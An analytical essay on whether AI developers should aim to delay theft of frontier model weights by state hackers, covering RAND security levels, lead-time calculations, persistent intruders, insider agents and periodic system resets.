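# Objections to delaying the theft of frontier AI weights as a security goal

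## What does it mean to delay the theft of a frontier model, and why do some people aim for it?

An AI developer that aims for theft delay tries to lengthen the time before a capable attacker, typically a foreign intelligence service, steals one of its most advanced models. The more ambitious goal is to prevent such theft permanently. Many people doubt that an AI company can do that against a state such as China, at least in the next few years, and some of them conclude that security should aim for delay instead. Others reply that the extra time is worth little, or that the effort to gain it does harm.

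### Weights, and what a thief can do with them

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on at least billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training until the function gives good answers. Anyone who has the file containing the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A frontier model is one that is among the most capable in existence at the time, whether or not its developer has released it.

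Most of the expense is in producing the weights. In a study of how to protect them, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so a thief could have generated a billion tokens for under $5,000. These prices are out of date, and a state that wanted to run thousands of copies at once would also need many chips. A thief would need the model's architecture too, which is the plan for how the weights fit together, but RAND thought an attacker might infer it from the weights.

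Some of a developer's safeguards are separate from the model's weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the security blog ai.rud.is, describes how Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, offers one set of weights under two names: Fable 5, which has broad filters against dangerous requests, and Mythos 5, which has fewer filters and is available only to invited users. Someone who stole the weights could run them without any outside filters. The company also couldn't cut off the thief's access, because it couldn't remove a copy from another country's machines.

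A rival can also profit from a developer's work without stealing its weights. One way is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It requires only the access of an ordinary customer, and Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of doing it, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026). The resulting model may be worse than the original. A rival can also steal algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods and code for training and running models, but must then gather the data and pay for a training run. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to guard than these secrets. The weights take up terabytes, and most people who use a model never need to read the whole file, while many engineers have to know the architecture and can remember it when they leave.

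### RAND's five security levels

How well a company protects its weights depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from attacks on outdated software to bribery, extortion and armed break-ins, and asked experts how feasible each would be for attackers of different strength. It used the results to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system reaches a level when it can probably stop the attackers RAND assigns to that level. RAND also sketched a benchmark for each level, a minimum set of security measures that includes all those for the levels below.

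| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews, bug bounties |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
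| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, limits on data output built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 can involve the same states but differ in how badly the state wants the weights. An SL4 system should withstand the kind of operation that a leading state can mount more than a hundred times a year, while SL5 concerns the few operations that such a state prioritizes most. RAND describes one of these top-priority operations as roughly equal to a thousand specialists, with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

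In 2024 RAND wrote that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. The experts behind the scale agreed closely on the two lowest levels but much less on the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against everyone, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels therefore provide common terms but rely on a good deal of expert guesswork, and a company that completed every item on the SL4 list could not be sure of keeping a state out.

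### Where the leading companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who now directs research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has studied the companies' practices. She said on the record that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she put well below what defending against China would require (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). She wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and security expertise with the companies, according to UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser,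 told the *Financial Times* that the companies could do a lot more and should be legally required to.

Anthropic's own account is consistent with this. According to ai.rud.is, the company's risk report of 14 August 2026 described its protections as a defence against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. The company said they did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that attack through chains of previously unknown software flaws, and added that no frontier developer could yet stop such attackers. Because this admission runs against Anthropic's commercial interest, it is better evidence than the anonymous rating. It also fits "just below SL3" fairly well, because RAND counts insiders among the attackers SL3 must stop, though how far RAND's disgruntled employee overlaps with Anthropic's sophisticated insider is a matter of interpretation. For OpenAI, the December rating rests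 only on Rosen and the two unnamed sources.

The August report listed ten controls on the weights, including approval by two people before anyone gets access, hardware security keys and a cap on how fast data can leave the network. Anthropic blacked out the caveats for six of them in the public version, so outsiders cannot tell how well the controls work. The company also gave reasons to expect that protecting the weights will get harder. It is adding data centres from providers whose security varies, it expects attackers to improve faster than defences, and closing legitimate routes to a model's abilities makes stealing the weights more attractive.

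In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as updated on 19 October 2026, Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It has prototyped its main workflows under extreme precautions, including "air-gapped" networks with no outside connection, and plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. In May, though, it was sceptical that isolated networks could be feasible within one to two years. It also declined to promise any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers, even for its existing protections.

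### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that a panel of experts writes for governments, found no publicly documented theft of frontier weights as of December 2025. Reporting on the companies' security has revealed no confirmed case since then. The closest recorded cases are two leaks, one of a Meta language model that appeared online in early 2023 and one of a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. RAND counted at least one of these, and arguably both, as a permanent leak of one of the most capable models of its time. In both cases, people outside the company already had copies and someone passed one on, so no state had broken in.

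In April 2026, Anthropic had a breach that fell short of model theft. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to models on the company's servers. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, for roughly two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took weights. Anthropic was able to contain the breach within 90 minutes of hearing about it because the model had never left its own machines.

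The lack of any publicly known theft of a frontier model is weak evidence that none has happened. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-funded state operations they knew of had never become public. A state that had stolen a frontier model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the victim might not know about it.

### Prevention and delay differ by degree

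The goals of preventing theft and delaying it overlap, because definitions of prevention tend to cover a limited period. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has used "state-proof" to mean that a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would have an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing over two years. He takes this to correspond roughly to SL5. Some people with experience of high-assurance security think even that target is hopeless for a file in daily use, and doubt that any company would accept the isolation it requires.

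A company can meet the goal of delaying theft and still face a large risk of losing the weights later. If the risk of theft stays constant, at a rate *h* per year, the chance that the weights are still safe after *t* years is e^(−*ht*). An 80 percent chance of lasting two years corresponds to *h* ≈ 0.11, and a 90 percent chance to *h* ≈ 0.05. At these rates, the chance that someone has stolen the weights within ten years is between 41 and 67 percent. Theft becomes more likely than not after about six years at the higher rate and thirteen at the lower. A company with much weaker defences, which has an even chance of losing its weights in any given year, reaches that point after one year.

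So "state-proof" security in Greenblatt's sense is a long delay, and the weaker company has a short one. The two differ in the value of *h*, which still matters a great deal in practice, because a model that stays safe for six years will have long since fallen behind the frontier, while one that stays safe for a year may not have. The constant rate is also a simplification, because attackers learn. If Anthropic is right that they will improve faster than defences, the later years are more dangerous than the formula implies. RAND estimated the feasibility of each type of attack for a single operation, and warned that the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts.

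Some controls delay theft directly by limiting the rate of exfiltration, the transfer of stolen data out of the victim's systems. If a weights file held two terabytes and an attacker could move one megabyte per second without tripping a limit, the transfer would take 23 days, during which a monitoring team could notice it. At a hundred megabytes per second, it would take less than six hours. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that would hardly disturb legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive to it.

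### The case for buying time

The argument for delay starts with timing. Anthropic thinks it plausible that as soon as early 2027 its systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that include weapons development and AI itself. Its deadline for a broad round of security improvements is July 2027, and it doubts that it can isolate its networks in time. If those forecasts are even roughly right, some very consequential models will exist before anyone can protect them to SL5. During that period, companies will be unable to prevent theft permanently and can only choose how long to delay it.

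One use for the time is safety work. A developer that finds a fault in a new model can hold it back, study it and retrain it. Once a rival has the weights, holding the model back no longer keeps it out of use, and the developer faces more pressure to press ahead. A developer's lead is the time between when it reaches a capability and when a specific rival has it, by any route. A developer with a year's lead can use some of that time to be cautious, but theft can cut the lead to the few weeks the thief needs to get the model running.

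Delaying theft also gives defenders time. When Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was a leap in offensive hacking ability, it kept the model from general release and started Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software first. That plan works only while attackers lack the model. Encryption is a larger example. In December 2026, Daily Sabah reports, the US National Security Agency called unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, though it and other US officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. Anthropic and OpenAI were among the companies urging everyone to adopt stronger encryption at once, according to the same report. Banks and governments can switch in the time before an adversary steals the discoveries or makes them independently. But Gupta notes that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages in the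 hope of reading them later, and switching won't protect the messages they have stored.

Negotiation is slower than either. A government that hopes to agree with a rival on limits to dangerous models can offer restraint as long as the rival lacks those models. After a theft, it can no longer offer restraint over the stolen model, and the rival has less reason to sign. Little policy exists for this situation. Anthropic has given itself until 15 January 2027 to publish a framework for influencing the pace of AI development or explain why it decided against one. Governments would then have to take up any framework it published.

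Delay also has a practical advantage as a goal because partial success counts. A company that has built five of the eight independent layers of security required for SL5 has not reached SL5, but those five layers may still add months to an attacker's work. Pursuing delay also has drawbacks, which Rosen says include slower development, and it rests on the assumption that somebody will use the extra months.

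Critics attack the case at five points:

- An intruder whom security has slowed but not expelled may keep a foothold, hidden access to the company's systems or staff, and take every later model as it appears.
- A patient state may ignore today's models and save its best means of attack for the decisive one, the model whose possession would change the balance between states.
- Rivals may reach the same capability soon afterwards by their own research, by distillation or with leaked methods, so that a long theft delay yields only a short lead.
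- Partial protection may make companies and governments feel safer than they are, and lead them to build more dangerous models or race harder.
- A rival that finds theft closed to it may turn to sabotage or to a preventive attack, the use of force to stop a future advantage.

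## How much does slowing theft lengthen a lead?

Delaying a theft by a month adds less than a month to a developer's expected lead, because a rival can also catch up without stealing anything. The amount it adds depends mainly on how soon the rival would have caught up on its own.

### Adding up the routes

Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to study a related question, whether a laboratory should publish or withhold an AI model's weights. A state that cannot download the weights may still steal them, develop a similar model, distil one, buy access through an intermediary, or use a model that a foreign company has released. Commey gives each route a constant rate of success, and the state has the capability as soon as any one route succeeds. If the routes are independent, the expected wait is one divided by the sum of their rates.

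The same rule works for theft delay. If *T* is the mean theft time and *C* the mean catch-up time, then:

expected lead = 1 / (1/*T* + 1/*C*) = *TC* / (*T* + *C*)

The catch-up time can itself combine several routes, which makes it shorter than the average time for any one of them. For example, a rival might need an average of 24 months through its own research, 12 through distillation and 24 through leaked methods. Its combined rate would be 1/24 + 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/6 per month, so its average catch-up time would be six months.

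The table gives the expected lead, in months, over a fast rival and a slow one.

| Mean theft time | Catch-up time of 6 months | Catch-up time of 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 12 months | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 36 months | 5.1 | 14.4 |
| Theft impossible | 6.0 | 24.0 |

If better security raises the mean theft time from 3 months to 12, the lead over the fast rival grows by two months and the lead over the slow one by more than five. Even perfect security cannot push the expected lead past the rival's catch-up time, so delaying theft is most valuable against slow rivals.

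Each extra month of theft time also adds less to the lead than the one before. Differentiating the formula shows that an extra month adds *p*² months, where *p* is the chance that theft succeeds before the other routes do. With a theft time of three months, *p* is 2/3 for the fast rival and 8/9 for the slow one, so an extra month adds 0.44 months to the lead over the fast rival and 0.79 over the slow one. With a theft time of twelve months, it adds only 0.11 and 0.44 months, respectively.

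These are averages, and the actual lead could be much shorter or longer. A developer that needs six clear months to fix something has a 5 percent chance of getting them if the rival is fast and the theft time is three months. Raising the theft time to twelve months brings that chance to 22 percent. For the slow rival, the chance rises from 11 to 47 percent.

Commey mainly argues that withholding a model delays only those who lack other routes to it. A state that already has an equivalent model has no catching up to do, so no amount of security produces a lead over it. He adds that restriction can even favour such states, because hospitals, small firms and volunteer programmers who could use the model for defence may have no other way to get it. In his baseline case, which uses illustrative numbers, sophisticated adversaries find a substitute after 12.6 months on average and ordinary defenders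 after about 17. Nobody has measured how long sophisticated actors take across all routes, and he does not separate theft from the rest. Eliminating theft would double the adversaries' expected wait to about 25 months if theft made up half of the total rate at which they find substitutes, but would raise it to only about 16 months if theft made up a fifth.

The rates add up across victims too. Suppose that three companies have equally capable models, that a state would need three months on average to steal from any one of them, and that its catch-up time is 24 months. On average, the state would have a model in just under a month. If one company alone raises its theft time to twelve months, the expected lead grows by about nine days. If all three do so, the expected lead grows to 3.4 months. If only one company improves its security, it therefore adds little to its country's lead, unless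 its model is well ahead of the others.

### If the routes are linked or the rates change

Commey acknowledges that his model leaves out common shocks, which are events that affect several routes at once. He also models access as all or nothing, although a substitute that is good enough for finding software flaws may not be for breaking into a network unaided. The catch-up time therefore depends on the capability.

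Constant rates describe research poorly, because they imply that a rival that has worked on a model for a year is no closer to finishing than when it began. If the rival's completion date is fixed and only the theft is left to chance, the expected lead is *T*(1 − e^(−*C*/*T*)). If both dates are fixed, the lead is the shorter of the two times. The same holds if the times vary in exact proportion to each other, as they roughly might if the states that are best at espionage were also the best at AI research.

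| Assumption | Lead over the fast rival as theft time rises from 3 to 12 months | Lead over the slow rival |
|---|---|---|
| Independent routes, constant rates | 2.0 to 4.0 | 2.7 to 8.0 |
| Fixed date for the rival's research, constant theft rate | 2.6 to 4.7 | 3.0 to 10.4 |
| Both dates fixed, or times in perfect step | 3 to 6 | 3 to 12 |

The benefit is larger against the slow rival in every row, so the main result doesn't depend on constant rates. In the bottom row, though, the first three months of delay count in full against the fast rival, and the other six add nothing to the lead.

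The routes are also linked when one helps another. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They can train on American models' outputs, use proven methods, and buy training data after it has become cheap. Stolen weights give a similar advantage, because a rival can use one stolen model to help build the next. Security would then lengthen the catch-up time as well as the theft time. If the fast rival's catch-up time rose from six months to eight, the expected lead in the worked example would be 4.8 months instead of 4.

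The link can also work against the defender, because a state that finds theft too hard may move money and people from spying to research. If that cut the slow rival's catch-up time from 24 months to 12, the lead would be six months instead of eight, still well above the original 2.7. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) formally models such switching by AI users, and finds that raising the cost of one channel can leave uncontrolled spread unchanged or make it worse.

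A thief also needs hardware and time to get a stolen model running. Commey gives the example of Kimi K3, a Chinese model with published weights, whose developer recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. A small hospital can download the model but may not have the chips to run it. A state with large data centres may need little time to set up a stolen model, but any time it does need adds to the lead.

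### What security costs the defender's own pace

Stricter security would probably also delay the leader's own model, an effect this section has so far left out. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage gives several reasons in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. If fewer employees can use the weights, fewer can contribute to a project. If a company divides information among separate teams, fewer people look at each research problem. Researchers may find the rules so irritating that they join a competitor or leave the country, and requiring security clearances would exclude many of the foreign citizens American companies depend on.

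The measures most likely to stop theft by a state are among the most disruptive. According to Gupta, the changes Rosen thinks necessary include cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and limiting employees' access, all of which could slow the development and improvement of models. UDN reports her saying the slower pace would have a real economic cost.

As a rough estimate, if security makes the leader finish *k* months late while the rival's research continues as before, the rival's catch-up time, counted from the leader's new finish date, shrinks from *C* to *C* − *k*. With a theft time of twelve months and a slowdown of two, the lead over the fast rival falls from four months to three, which removes half of the gain, while the lead over the slow rival falls only from 8 to 7.8. The developer would be no better off than with weak security if the slowdown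 reached 3.6 months against the fast rival, or more than 20 against the slow one.

Brundage says that a measure that halved the speed of a company's research would be untenable if its nearest competitor were a few months behind. A one-year project would take two years, and the fast rival would finish about six months before the leader. But the leader would still be ahead of the slow rival by an expected six months, more than double its lead with weak security. A slowdown that would ruin a company in its own market can therefore lengthen a country's lead over a distant adversary.

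Companies have to worry about both kinds of rival. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argues that if it slowed down to add safeguards while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision of the company's safety policy, gave his personal views on state-proof security in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 post. He saw no plausible way to achieve it within about two years without pausing AI development, potentially for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. A two-year pause by the leader would give the slow rival all the time it needs to catch up.

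Most security measures cost far less than that, as Brundage himself says. Like RAND, he thinks weights are easier to guard than methods, because few people need the file itself. He also wants governments to fund some of the research and publish the results, so that each company doesn't have to work everything out alone. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 controls that a company could introduce step by step in six to twelve months. But SL3 isn't meant to stop states, so this estimate applies only to moderate security.

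If the whole American industry slowed down, it might also lose less of its lead than the subtraction suggests. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from. This effect would be much smaller if only one American company slowed down, because Chinese companies could learn from its competitors' models instead.

A longer lead is also less useful if strict security slows the work done during it. In *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a staff member at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research writes in a personal capacity that strict security may hurt safety research more than other AI work. Much safety research involves testing the most capable model available in many different ways, which requires broad access. Under strict security, researchers would have to wait for approval to run experiments and could not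 always export enough data to study a model's inner workings. If they worked at half speed, doubling the lead from two months to four would produce no more safety research. The author still considers this slowdown a small sacrifice when the technology could cause extreme harm.

### What are the months for?

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, doubts that a temporary lead is worth much. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, he asks people who want America to beat China to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, what they would do after winning. He expects America to get there a year before China, or two at most. A public success would show other countries that AGI is possible and give them a reason to hurry. The winner could sabotage China's projects by hacking, seek international approval for air strikes on them, share the technology, or simply enjoy a year of rapid economic growth until the Chinese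 systems arrived. Gwern sees no point in winning if the winner isn't willing to stop its rivals and has no other plan.

Gwern's historical comparison is the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project continued after it was clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival programme, and the American bomb ensured that the Soviet Union would want one. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a nuclear attack on Moscow. Gwern says this could in theory have preserved the American monopoly, but it was never going to happen. Gwern also does not accept "ask the AGIs" as an answer, because the only workable plans they propose may be ones the leader has already rejected.

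Gwern argues against the decision to race, and a government could agree with him and still want to keep thieves away from models that companies are building anyway. But his question also applies to a lead gained through better security. The Apollo staff member asks a similar question about companies that reach AGI less than a year before others do, and expects that only strong intervention by the US government could stop AGI from spreading to many parties. The staff member still thinks imperfect security helps, because the number and kind of groups that have AGI may matter.

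A temporary lead is enough for some purposes. If a bank replaces its encryption or a software company fixes a flaw during the lead, that work still protects them after the rival catches up. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want to extend America's lead over China to gain negotiating leverage and time to manage risks.

In Commey's model, if defenders complete a protective task at rate *μ* and the rival obtains the capability at rate *λ*, the defenders finish first with probability *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*). For a task that takes six months on average, raising the theft time from 3 months to 12 improves their chance from 25 to 40 percent against the fast rival and from 31 to 57 percent against the slow one. But extra lead is of little use to defenders who are slow to act on it. In Commey's own example, protection takes two years on average and the adversary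 needs three months. A one-year head start then succeeds only 11 percent of the time, and lengthening it barely helps.

A more ambitious reply to Gwern is that the leader can keep advancing while others catch up. Once AI systems can do most AI research, a lead of a few months could be long enough to build one or two more generations of models. Suppose country X has a system that can automate 90 percent of the tasks in AI research. Working at full speed, X would need four months to train a significantly better system, and then another four to train one far more capable than any human. Country Y has a fifth of X's computing power, so with the same starting system it would need about 20 months for each step.

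If Y steals the starting system, X should still finish 32 months ahead, but neither side can be sure of these numbers. X thinks Y might need as little as five months, and X expects to need eight, so it has a strong reason to hurry. If Y has to build the starting system itself, it will need about 18 months, or perhaps 12 if things go well. Even if Y takes only 12 months and then needs only five more, X has 17 months for work that takes eight at full speed. X could devote half of its computing power to safety research, finish in 16 months, and use the time to negotiate with Y over ways to verify commitments and share the benefits.

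In this scenario, the theft takes away the margin that would have allowed X to be careful, although Y still has too few chips to be the more likely winner. If X doesn't know about the theft, it might continue at half speed for the full 16 months, and Y could overtake it.

This partly answers Gwern, since it gives the leader something specific to do with the extra time, but it doesn't show that the leader would do it. X could just as well use the 17 months to build the final system at full speed and then dominate Y. If X did neither, Y would eventually catch up. The months are valuable only to a leader that already intends to use them for safety or a settlement.

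The reply also depends on research speeding up as AI systems improve. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* explains that better systems do more research, which produces still better systems, but that each improvement is harder to find than the last because researchers make the easy ones first. If the difficulty grows faster than the systems' research ability, the second step in the scenario might take much longer than four months, and a lead of a few months would not lengthen. Fist and colleagues think there is empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but find it less clear how much this automation would accelerate AI capabilities.

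Finally, the calculation assumes that Y steals at most one system. X needs four months to train its next system, and if Y can steal that one too as soon as it is finished, training it gives X no lead over Y.

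## If an attacker stays inside a company's systems, does delaying one theft protect the next model?

Delaying one theft does not by itself protect the next model. An intruder who keeps access after stealing one model does not have to break in again to steal the next, so the company's defenses against break-ins delay only the first theft. The company still gains the time it takes the intruder to copy out each new file, and may gain more by removing the intruder and starting afresh.

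### Why the delay might count only once

The objection starts from the claim that getting in is the hard part of a theft. A state may have to recruit an employee, discover a software flaw that nobody else knows about, or work its way from an office computer to the machines that hold the weights. Once inside, it can leave itself a way back. AI companies release new models every few months but keep most of their staff, networks and suppliers, so the intruder may still have access to the systems where the next model is stored.

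Suppose a state needs twelve months to break into a company's systems and two more to copy out the weights. The first theft takes fourteen months, but if the state stays inside, each later one takes two. The expected lead over a rival is *TC*/(*T* + *C*), where *T* is the time to theft and *C* is the rival's catch-up time. If *C* is 24 months, the expected lead is almost nine months for the first model and less than two for each later one.

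### How long state hackers have stayed inside other organisations

Some of the best-documented footholds belong to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that breaks into American utilities, transport and communications networks. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported signs that the group had kept its access to some victims for at least five years (*PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*). The hackers went back to the same organisations, often over several years, to check and renew that access. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) puts the number of infiltrated networks in the hundreds.

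The hackers spent about ten months in the systems of one victim, a small utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months*. The FBI alerted the utility in November 2023, and investigators then traced the intrusion back to February of that year (CyberInsider's *Chinese State Hackers Maintained Year-Long Access to U.S. Electric Utility Network*).

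*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intrusions closer to the AI industry. Google investigated suspected Chinese hackers who used BRICKSTORM, a program that gives hackers hidden access to a network, against American law firms, software providers and technology companies. The hackers went unnoticed for 393 days on average. The average for cyberattacks in general is 11 days (Assured, 2025), though many of those are probably by criminals who soon reveal themselves by demanding money. Google's figure is rough because many victims no longer had logs from the time of the break-in, and it leaves out intrusions that nobody has found yet.

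A related campaign ran from mid-2024 or earlier until early 2026. Investigators uncovered it when they noticed a victim's backup systems communicating with the hackers' servers, according to Help Net Security's *China-linked hackers exploited Dell zero-day since 2024 (CVE-2026-22769)* (2026). After investigations in several countries, CISA (2025) and its partners warned that hackers were seeking long-term access to networks worldwide. Those hackers' activity overlaps with that of Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, which is known for breaking into telecommunications companies.

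Russian intelligence hackers reached their targets through a supplier, the American software company SolarWinds. They were inside its systems by September 2019, and from March 2020 they hid malicious code in updates that went to thousands of customers, including US government agencies. The security company FireEye discovered the operation that December while investigating a theft of its own tools.

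Two cases that came to light in 2026 may be longer still. A China-linked group called Velvet Ant spent nearly a decade inside one unnamed organisation, according to Help Net Security's *China-linked spies backdoored authentication stack to stay hidden for years* (2026). In Taiwan, investigators found hacking software at a manufacturer and suspect it had been there for thirteen years, according to The Hacker News' *Daxin Resurfaces in Taiwan Alongside Stupig Pre-Login SYSTEM Backdoor* (2026). The thirteen-year estimate is much less certain, because it rests on dates inside the files, which indicate when the software was built rather than when it was installed, and the computer only began sending security data in May 2026.

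The intrusions into US agencies that became public in late 2026 provide little evidence about long stays. In early December, the *New York Times* reported that US officials suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI hacking tool called Artex to breach systems connected to the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. Investigators had yet to establish whether the hackers obtained anything particularly sensitive, and China denied responsibility, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*. The CIA breach reportedly happened several weeks before it became public (IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Exposes System Used by US Spies To Track Social Media*), but that doesn't show how long the hackers were inside.

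These intrusions matter more for the claim that getting in is the hard part. The FBI warned in November that attackers using Artex had sometimes gained privileged access to a network in less than three hours, according to Gulf News. If every network were that quick to enter, an intruder would have little need to stay inside, because it could break in again whenever a new model was ready. But Artex typically tries known flaws that the victim has not yet fixed, according to Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI*. A company that quickly fixes such flaws on the systems around its weights should still be hard to break into.

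### Human agents and suppliers

A foothold can also be an employee who secretly works for a foreign intelligence service. That employee may get access to each new model as part of the job, and rebuilding the servers doesn't remove that access.

Dean (2025) estimated how common such agents might be in *Security Forecast*, which he wrote to support AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop through that year. He assumed that the other side controlled about 0.5 percent, or five, of the roughly 1,000 people with access to the leading American company's most important recent secrets. He based this share on the proportion of spies among the Manhattan Project's most important staff, and assumed it would peak at 1 percent in 2026.

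If 200 employees have access to the weights and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being an attacker's agent, the chance that at least one is an agent is 87 percent. If only 20 have access, the chance falls to 18 percent, so a company can make this kind of foothold much less likely by giving fewer people access. Requiring two people to approve each use of the weights also helps, because a single agent then has to deceive or recruit a colleague.

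Suppliers are harder for a company to check than its own machines. Even after cleaning those machines, the company may let the intruder back in by installing an update from an infected supplier. Google's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026) describes a recent attack of this type on the software maker AOMEI.

Physical equipment can stay in place even after a government has decided it is a risk. According to SC Media's *Chinese telecom companies retain US network ties despite security concerns*, a US House committee found that three Chinese state-owned telecommunications companies still had equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States years after regulators tried to remove them. In The Tribune's *US House panel flags Chinese telecom presence in US network ecosystem*, the committee explains that the regulator could limit what the companies sold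 but could not remove their equipment. One company's network appeared on routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used, though the committee did not allege that any employee took part.

### Why a store of weights may be different

Volt Typhoon's stay inside its victims' networks is the longest that US agencies have confirmed, but it is a poor guide to model theft. Some of the victims were small organisations with limited security. The hackers also took little except passwords and information about the network, because they wanted to be ready to disrupt services during a crisis. They could wait without doing much, whereas someone who wants a model has to move a very large file.

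The attackers who used BRICKSTORM hid on devices that their owners seldom monitored and often hadn't inventoried. An AI company can keep its weights on a limited set of known, closely watched machines. The CIA system that hackers breached needed access to outside websites, while the agencies' classified systems generally have no internet connection, according to WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA's unclassified computer system* (2026). A weights store falls between the two, because nobody needs to browse the web from it, but a model that serves customers has to exchange text with them.

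However, the BRICKSTORM intruders did get into technology companies, and in multiple cases downloaded collections of source code. The software in Taiwan could reach isolated parts of a network through a chain of other infected machines, so separating the weights from the office network would not have been enough to stop it. I therefore expect that a determined state could stay in an AI company's ordinary office systems for a year or more, but the known cases are much weaker evidence that it could stay undetected near the weights.

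### Resetting on a schedule

A company that does not know whether it has an intruder can still rebuild its systems periodically. Marten van Dijk, Ari Juels, Alina Oprea and Ronald Rivest analysed this problem in 2013 with a game called FlipIt. A defender and an attacker compete for control of one resource, such as a server. Either can take control at any time by making a move, but neither can see who is in control until they move. A player's score is the share of time they are in control minus a penalty for their moves. The defender's move represents a reset, such as reinstalling all software from clean copies and replacing every password and key.

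In the original game, a move takes effect at once, but a real intruder needs time to get back in. This delay is easy to add to the game. If the defender resets every *P* months and re-entry takes *r* months, the intruder is inside for *P* − *r* months of each cycle, or 1 − *r*/*P* of the time. When re-entry takes three months, the intruder is inside 75 percent of the time with yearly resets and 25 percent of the time with resets every four months.

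By the same formula, resetting every three months would keep the intruder out completely, but only if re-entry always took at least three months. If re-entry instead happens at a constant rate and takes three months on average, the share becomes 1 − (*r*/*P*)(1 − e^(−*P*/*r*)).

| Time between resets | Intruder inside, if re-entry always takes 3 months | Intruder inside, if re-entry takes 3 months on average |
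|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 75% | 75% |
| 4 months | 25% | 45% |
| 3 months | 0% | 37% |
| 1 month | 0% | 15% |

Frequent resets help in both columns, but they help less if the intruder can get back in quickly. If AI tools cut re-entry time to one week, the intruder would still be inside more than three-quarters of the time, even with monthly resets.

Van Dijk and his co-authors found that resetting on a fixed schedule works badly against an attacker who can find out when the last reset happened, because the attacker can time a return to follow each one. Irregular intervals make this harder. They also found that a defender who resets often enough can make attacking unprofitable, so the attacker gives up. A state with a billion-dollar budget for one operation might not give up so easily.

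### Why it is hard to throw an intruder out

The model assumes that every reset works. Velvet Ant had three separate ways back into its victim's systems, so removing one or two would not have kept it out. Help Net Security reports that a faulty replacement could have locked the administrators out of their own machines, and that the team had to test every change in advance and prepare ways to undo it.

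Intruders also react to investigations. Yoder and colleagues report that in one case, hackers installed a new copy of the BRICKSTORM malware after the victim had started investigating, and set it to stay silent until a date months away. A company that declared itself clean because it found no suspicious traffic would have missed it.

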